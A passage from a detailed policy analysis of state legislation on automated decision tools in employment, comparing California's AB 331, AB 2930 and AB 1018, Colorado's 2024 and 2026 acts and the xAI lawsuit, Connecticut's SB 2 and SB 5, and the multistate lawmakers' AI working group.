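A rejected applicant can still sue under existing discrimination law. AB 2930 and AB 1018 both expressly preserved claims under California's fair employment and civil rights statutes. The 2024 Colorado act also left other claims untouched. Its presumption of reasonable care and its defence for companies that found and fixed violations applied only when the attorney general sued, so an employer could not have used either against an applicant's own discrimination claim.

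Besides preserving existing claims, AB 331 might have let an applicant win where she had no case under older law. It defined algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified" different treatment or effects, while AB 2930 and the 2024 Colorado act required the discrimination to be unlawful.

One version of AB 1018 would also have made a company's compliance with the bill relevant, but not conclusive, in a discrimination suit. The drafters may have removed this provision on 28 August.

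Colorado's 2026 act is much more detailed. Complying with it is no defence to a discrimination claim, and neither is the fact that software influenced the decision. If both the developer and the deployer are at fault, the court must divide the blame between them. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, marketed or agreed to, and the system materially influenced the decision.

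If a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the developer 70 percent at fault and the employer 30 percent, the developer owes $70,000 and the employer $30,000. The act does not create *joint and several liability*, which would let the applicant collect the whole sum from either of them, though it leaves in place whatever existing law allows. If the developer is bankrupt, she may therefore lose most of her award.

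The act voids contract clauses that would make an employer cover a software developer's liability under Colorado's discrimination laws for the developer's own acts or omissions. The developer can still enforce such a clause if the employer used the tool in an unintended way and the developer had supplied the required documentation. Both sides may also buy insurance.

These provisions partly make up for the loss of impact assessments. A developer that cannot make its customers cover its liability has a financial reason to test for bias, even though no rule requires it. The strength of that incentive depends on how often applicants sue, and they seldom have the overall results that would show them they have a case. AB 1018 copied Colorado's cure period but had no rule for dividing fault and did not ban contracts that shift liability to customers.

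### Why Colorado never enforced its first act

The legislature postponed the 2024 act's start date from 1 February 2026 to 30 June. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company made six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. It argued, among other things, that the act forced developers to promote the state's views on contested subjects such as racial justice.

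The federal government moved to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* connects the move to a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force for AI litigation.

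The Justice Department argued that the act violated the Equal Protection Clause, the constitutional guarantee that states treat people equally under the law. It objected that companies would have to prevent even unintentional differences in effect between groups, and that the act excused some discrimination meant to advance "diversity". The first objection seems weaker than it sounds because the act covered only differences that were already unlawful. The second had a clearer target in the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which excluded systems used solely to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. But that exception applied only under the 2024 act, so companies still had to follow other discrimination laws.

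The parties in xAI's lawsuit jointly asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines because the legislature might replace the act. On 27 April, a magistrate judge ordered that companies would face no investigation or penalty for anything they did up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The governor signed the replacement 17 days later.

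The court's order may have protected companies more than it seemed to at the time. Apart from a few listed provisions, the 2026 act takes effect only on 1 January 2027, and the clause that repeals the 2024 act is not on the list. Read literally, this left the 2024 act in effect after 30 June. The legislature presumably meant the 2024 act never to apply, and press reports treat it as already repealed.

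The replacement has no general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and no diversity exception, so the Justice Department's two objections do not apply to it. It is unclear whether the parties have formally ended the case. The old act has remained a political target. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a federal proposal still specifically mentioned the old act.

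Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules on explanations, corrections and human review by 1 January 2027, after public notice, written comments and at least one hearing. CCIA described the rulemaking as still under way in the summer of 2026, and it is unclear whether he has finished it since. The act starts to apply on the day the rules are due, so companies could have almost no time to adapt to them.

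Rules on the meaning of "materially influence" may take longer. The legislature brought some rulemaking powers into force immediately, but for the power to define this term it appears to have cited the wrong subsection, which covers adding parties to lawsuits. On a literal reading, the attorney general cannot use the power until January.

### Should applicants be able to sue?

Colorado has budgeted little for enforcement. The General Assembly gave the department of law $46,190 for the act in fiscal year 2026–27, assuming the department would need two-fifths of one employee. The act applies for only half of that year, so later budgets may be larger. Still, with so little staff time, the department can pursue few of the state's employers, landlords and lenders. Private suits would add enforcers at little cost to the state budget and could compensate applicants, which civil penalties do not.

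The case against private lawsuits is strongest for paperwork violations. If a company failed to send a required letter to 1,000 people and each could claim $1,000, their lawyers could demand $1 million for a lapse that may have harmed hardly anyone. A public official can drop such a case once the company sends the letters, but a private lawyer who earns fees from it has less reason to. AB 331's final version addressed this by requiring plaintiffs to prove discrimination and actual harm, though applicants can often already sue in such cases.

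In Colorado, an applicant who never gets her letter can only complain to the attorney general and hope that he acts. Without the letter, she may not know that software rejected her. It would fill this gap to let her ask a court to order the employer to send the letter, and if she could recover legal fees but no damages, there wouldn't be much risk of a windfall for lawyers. None of the five texts offered this. The earlier version of AB 331 came closest, but it would also have let her claim damages.

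## Coordination between lawmakers, and the bills in Connecticut and other states

Lawmakers in California, Colorado and many other states were drafting rules for automated decisions, and they could compare their work through a multistate group on AI. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, first spoke of convening it in May 2023, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. More than 60 legislators began meeting that September. By October 2024 the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group had over 200 members from more than 45 states.

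Maroney chaired the steering committee, which chose the topics. Its eleven members included Robert Rodriguez, the Colorado senator who sponsored the 2024 act; Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican; and Michelle Maldonado, a Virginia Democrat (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). The Future of Privacy Forum, which is funded by companies and foundations, convened the group, handled its administration and helped find speakers.

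The group's meetings alternated between open sessions with outside experts and closed sessions for lawmakers and their staff, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*. Participants could not disclose who had said what. The group did not aim to advance any particular bill, but its members could publish their own model bills.

Towards the end of 2024, 62 lawmakers from 32 states signed an open letter, which IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, published. Bauer-Kahan, Rodriguez, Maroney and Capriglione were among them. The signers stated three shared beliefs:

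- State AI policy should rest on strong consumer privacy laws.
- People have a right to know when AI is making a consequential decision about them.
- Humans must be able to oversee systems that make important decisions or manage critical infrastructure.

The lawmakers planned to release draft model bills by early January 2025 and collect comments in online sessions. They also wrote that a model bill from some members did not mean that any other member endorsed it.

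The three beliefs in the letter are much more modest than the bills several signers were sponsoring. None of them mentions impact assessments, discrimination or a right to sue. Colorado's 2026 act, which keeps notices and human review but drops impact assessments, fits the letter better than the 2024 act did.

### Which text borrowed from which

Little is on record about Bauer-Kahan's part. She signed the letter, which refers to "our multistate group", so she probably took part in some of the group's work. She is not on the published steering committee list, where California's only member is Maureen Mahoney of the state's privacy agency. *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024) lists six lawmakers who spoke at a joint public forum in April 2024, and she is not among them. It is unknown whether she brought drafts to the group or took any from it.

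AB 331 probably did not come out of the group, because Bauer-Kahan introduced it eight months before the first meeting. The signers say they had worked together since 2022, but they may have meant the earlier cooperation on privacy laws to which Maroney traced the group.

There is better evidence that other states borrowed from California. In their report for the Forum, Rice and colleagues trace the phrase "controlling factor" to AB 331. They also say that proposals elsewhere relied on the early California texts, which banned the use of tools that resulted in algorithmic discrimination, but they do not name the proposals. At least ten bills in 2024, including bills in Washington and Oklahoma, used the term "automated decision tool" or a close variant, though a shared term is weak evidence of copying.

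Colorado's first act mainly followed Connecticut. Maroney's 2024 bill, SB 2, introduced the phrase "substantial factor", which Colorado's drafters adopted. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Bill No. 2* (2024) required developers to use reasonable care against "any known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination". Colorado's act has the same phrase and the same rebuttable presumption of reasonable care.

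If an employer's tool turns out to discriminate, the employer may be liable under California's ban however hard it tried to prevent this. Under Connecticut's duty of care, a court would instead ask whether the employer's precautions were reasonable. Industry representatives preferred the duty of care, while consumer advocates worried that it departed from civil rights standards.

California later moved towards Connecticut's wording when AB 2930 adopted "substantial factor" with much the same definition. The working group may have carried the phrase from one state to the next, but the bills were public, so drafters could also have taken it directly from the text. The working group is even less needed as an explanation for the Colorado wording in AB 1018, which appeared in August 2026, 18 months after the Forum stopped convening the group.

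### Connecticut's three attempts

Maroney's first two bills failed. Connecticut passed a law on automated decisions in 2026, but it contained little of his original plan.

| | SB 2, April 2024 | SB 2, as the Senate passed it in May 2025 | SB 5, enacted 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Nine fields, including criminal assessments, health care and insurance | Education, employment, personal loans, public services, housing, legal services | Employment |
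| Role of the software | "capable of altering the outcome" | Capable of altering the outcome | "meaningfully alters the outcome" |
| Impact assessment | Deployers, yearly and after each substantial modification | None | None |
| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| After an adverse decision | Reasons, correction, appeal | Reasons, correction, appeal over incorrect data | Nothing |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
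| Fate | Passed the Senate, died in the House | Passed the Senate, died in the House | Signed 27 May 2026 |

Connecticut's 2024 bill closely resembled Colorado's first act. Rice's (2024) *Connecticut Senate Bill 2 Two-Pager Cheat Sheet* lists a risk-management policy, an appeal to a human where technically feasible, and lighter duties for some small businesses. The bill gave companies that found and fixed their own violations much the same defence as Colorado's act did. Unlike Colorado's act, the bill covered criminal assessments, and it gave companies 60 days to cure a violation during the first five months.

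The Connecticut bill died on the House calendar, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). MultiState's *The Return of Connecticut's SB 2* (2025) reports that Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat like Maroney, had threatened to veto it. Colorado enacted a bill modelled on Connecticut's.

Maroney tried again in 2025 with a bill that put a duty of reasonable care on developers, deployers and "integrators", who build another company's system into their own product. On 14 May the Senate removed that duty and most of the related provisions. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025) shows that the provisions on notices, reasons, corrections and appeals remained, but people could appeal only if the decision rested on incorrect personal data. A job applicant whom an automated tool had marked down for an accurately recorded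 career gap could not have appealed.

The amendment widened the bill in one respect by removing nearly all the exemptions. Every business that used AI to deal with consumers would have had to tell them it was doing so, as CBIA, the state's main business association, pointed out in *Senate Amends AI Bill, But Concerns Remain* (2025). The House put the bill on its calendar two days after the Senate vote. Bill Sponsor, a legislative tracking site, lists no later action.

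Connecticut's Senate dropped impact assessments a year before Colorado repealed its own requirement for them and 15 months before Bauer-Kahan removed them from AB 1018. xAI's lawsuit and the federal intervention may have hastened Colorado's repeal, but they cannot explain why lawmakers elsewhere had already begun to drop such requirements.

### What Connecticut enacted in 2026

Lamont signed SB 5 on 27 May 2026, 13 days after Colorado's governor signed the replacement act. Most of its 74 pages deal with subjects other than automated decisions, such as AI companions and catastrophic risks from the largest models (Evans, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026, *Connecticut’s New AI Law Mandates Disclosure of Automated Employment-Related Decision Technology*). Only seven sections cover automated decisions, all on employment. This fits a trend towards narrower AI bills, which IAPP's *Five trends in the new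 state AI legislative session* (2026) lists first.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) requires an employer using an automated decision tool to send job applicants a written notice before making a decision. The notice must give the tool's trade name and purpose, the kinds and sources of personal data it will use, and how the tool will assess that data. Colorado requires employers to disclose less at that stage. However, the Connecticut act does not entitle applicants rejected by the tool to an explanation, correction or appeal.

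The notice comes before the decision, but a score counts as a substantial factor only if it "meaningfully alters the outcome", which the employer cannot know until the recruiter has chosen somebody. A cautious employer will send the notice to everyone, but a less cautious one can skip it and argue afterwards that the score made no difference.

The start date may also leave a gap for tools already in use. The duty applies to an employer that "deploys" a tool on or after 1 October 2027, and the act defines deploying as putting a tool into use. An employer that starts using its tool in September 2027 could argue that the duty never applies to that tool. The legislature probably did not intend this, since old tools can be as biased as new ones.

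For violations up to the end of 2027, the attorney general may choose to give companies 60 days to fix the violation. Developers must give employers the information needed for the notices, and may agree by contract to take over all of the employer's duties.

Connecticut's act deals with discrimination by software through the state's ordinary employment discrimination law. It never uses the term "algorithmic discrimination", which has drawn scrutiny elsewhere, according to Holland & Knight's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*. An employer cannot defend itself by saying that software made the decision. The court or the state's human rights commission may also consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, what they found, and how the employer responded.

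This encourages employers to test without requiring them to. It also encourages them to act on the results, because ignoring a problem that a test found would presumably count against them. As in Colorado, though, the strength of the incentive depends on the threat of a suit.

A broader Connecticut bill on automated decisions at work, SB 435, passed the legislature's labour committee in April 2026. The bill, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Automated Decision Systems Protections for Employees* (2026), would have covered a process that merely "assists in making" a decision, which is close to California's "facilitate". It is unclear how far the bill went after the committee vote.

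### Virginia and Texas

Virginia's HB 2094 got the furthest of the related bills in 2025. Both chambers passed it, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it. It belonged to a group of bills that generally required developers to give information about their training data and processes to deployers, who then had to assess their systems for bias. MultiState grouped it with Maroney's bill.

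Capriglione's first bill in Texas was "more or less aligned with what Colorado did", according to Scott Babwah Brennen, who publishes annual reviews of state technology laws and was quoted by Lima-Strong (2025) in *How US States Are Shaping AI Policy Amid Federal Debate*. After objections from his own party and from civil society groups, Capriglione introduced a much shorter version in March 2025. It kept the name but dropped the rules on discrimination across important decisions, and dealt mainly with the government's own use of AI. The law Texas enacted came from this second version.

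Babwah Brennen saw a wider change behind both outcomes. Bills on algorithmic discrimination had once attracted supporters from both parties, but by mid-2025 they had largely collapsed outside Democratic states. He suspected that the word "discrimination" had made conservatives think of "woke ideology". Party seems to be only part of the explanation, since Connecticut's Democratic governor blocked a Democrat's bill in 2024.

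### The dispute over the group's influence

Free-market groups objected to the bills and to how lawmakers had prepared them. They feared that compulsory assessments would slow innovation and make it harder for new companies to adopt AI, according to *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work* from the R Street Institute, which was one of the critics. In January 2025, R Street researcher Adam Thierer publicly asked the Forum's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, about its role in promoting the legislation. Polonetsky called the Forum a "neutral facilitator". Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, accused the Forum of hiding its work to shape AI policy while receiving federal grants.

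Polonetsky answered the critics on 25 February 2025. He wrote that over 90 percent of the Future of Privacy Forum's funding came from the private sector, and that its government grants paid for other projects. He added that the Forum had played no part in the Texas bill, which Capriglione had worked on with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group. In the same statement, he withdrew the Forum from the working group to protect its reputation for neutrality.

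The charge that the group kept its existence secret is weak. Maroney had told a reporter about it before it first met, several members argued for their bills at a news conference in April 2024, and the Forum published the steering committee's names that October. Critics could not, however, find out who had argued for which wording in the closed sessions. That question is fair because companies funded the group's host, even though lawmakers everywhere discuss bills in private.

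The Forum was also more involved with the legislation than the term "neutral facilitator" suggests. Rice and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it had "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals". The group also discussed pending bills. In January 2025 it asked a speaker from EPIC (2025), the privacy advocates who later backed AB 1018, to comment on the Connecticut and Texas bills in particular, and EPIC advised making them stricter. None of this shows that the Forum drafted any of the bills.

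Consumer groups and unions said the bills were too weak because companies could escape the rules by having a person approve whatever the software recommended. The article on R Street's site reports that all the bills waived their requirements if there was "sufficient human review". That does not describe Connecticut's bill well, at least as the Senate passed it in 2025. In that version, the phrase appears in an exception for software that looks for patterns in decisions people have already made, and the exception does not apply if the software is a substantial factor in a decision.

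The complaint applies better to the thresholds. Since 2023, New York City has required audits and notices for hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Rice and colleagues relate that researchers who checked 391 employers found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Some of the other employers may not have used such tools, but an outsider cannot distinguish them from employers that used one and decided for themselves that it did not assist enough to count.

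Unions also objected to the bills' reliance on companies' own reports. Kjersten Forseth of Colorado's AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, opposed the 2024 act, saying it gave huge companies "an extra boot to push down on a worker or consumer" (Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues, 2024, *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes*).

Both EPIC and academic critics also wanted people to be able to sue. Workday, which sells human resources software, endorsed California's bill only after Bauer-Kahan had removed that right. Workday faced a suit for alleged discrimination by its hiring tool, so it had an obvious interest in the change. This partly explains why critics accused Maroney and Capriglione of promoting bills that industry had written. Maroney replied that an industry group, the Consumer Technology Association, was paying for advertisements against his bill. Industry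 was evidently divided, and Workday's support does not show that it wrote the bills.

Shelley Hughes, an Alaska Republican on the steering committee, offered a more general defence at the April 2024 news conference, saying that lawmakers can improve a law after they pass it. Colorado did revise its law, but it removed the assessments that the unions had already thought too weak.

### Did shared wording help?

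The lawmakers argued mainly that coordination would spare companies a patchwork of conflicting rules. Maroney said they had heard "loud and clear" from the technology industry that it disliked such a patchwork. He argued that common definitions would help and that each state could still adapt its bill. Polonetsky made the same case for the group in the statement that ended the Forum's role in it.

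The argument is sound, but the laws of 2026 do little to support it. An employer that hires in both Colorado and Connecticut will face two thresholds, two sets of exclusions and two kinds of notice. Both states require notice before the decision, but Colorado accepts a prominent public notice while Connecticut requires an individual one. Colorado also requires a letter after a rejection. The two laws do not conflict, because an employer can satisfy both by sending everyone the Connecticut notice and following Colorado's rules for rejections, but working out how to comply will still cost it money.

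Common wording also helps opponents, because they can easily demand in one state the concessions made in another. Business groups in California did this with Colorado's cure period.

It is unclear whether the working group still meets, or who convenes it if it does. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy has since started a similar body, the State AI Policy Forum, which first met on 26 September 2025. Kshirsagar's *The State AI Policy Forum* (2025) describes invitation-only sessions and a steering committee of legislators, with a focus on "understanding rather than advocacy". Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* treated it as a new group that offered legislators a fresh start, and it does not appear to be the old one renamed. Maroney now co-chairs an AI working group that first met around the start of September 2026, according to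 Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Connecticut’s AI Working Group Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026), but that group belongs to Connecticut's legislature.
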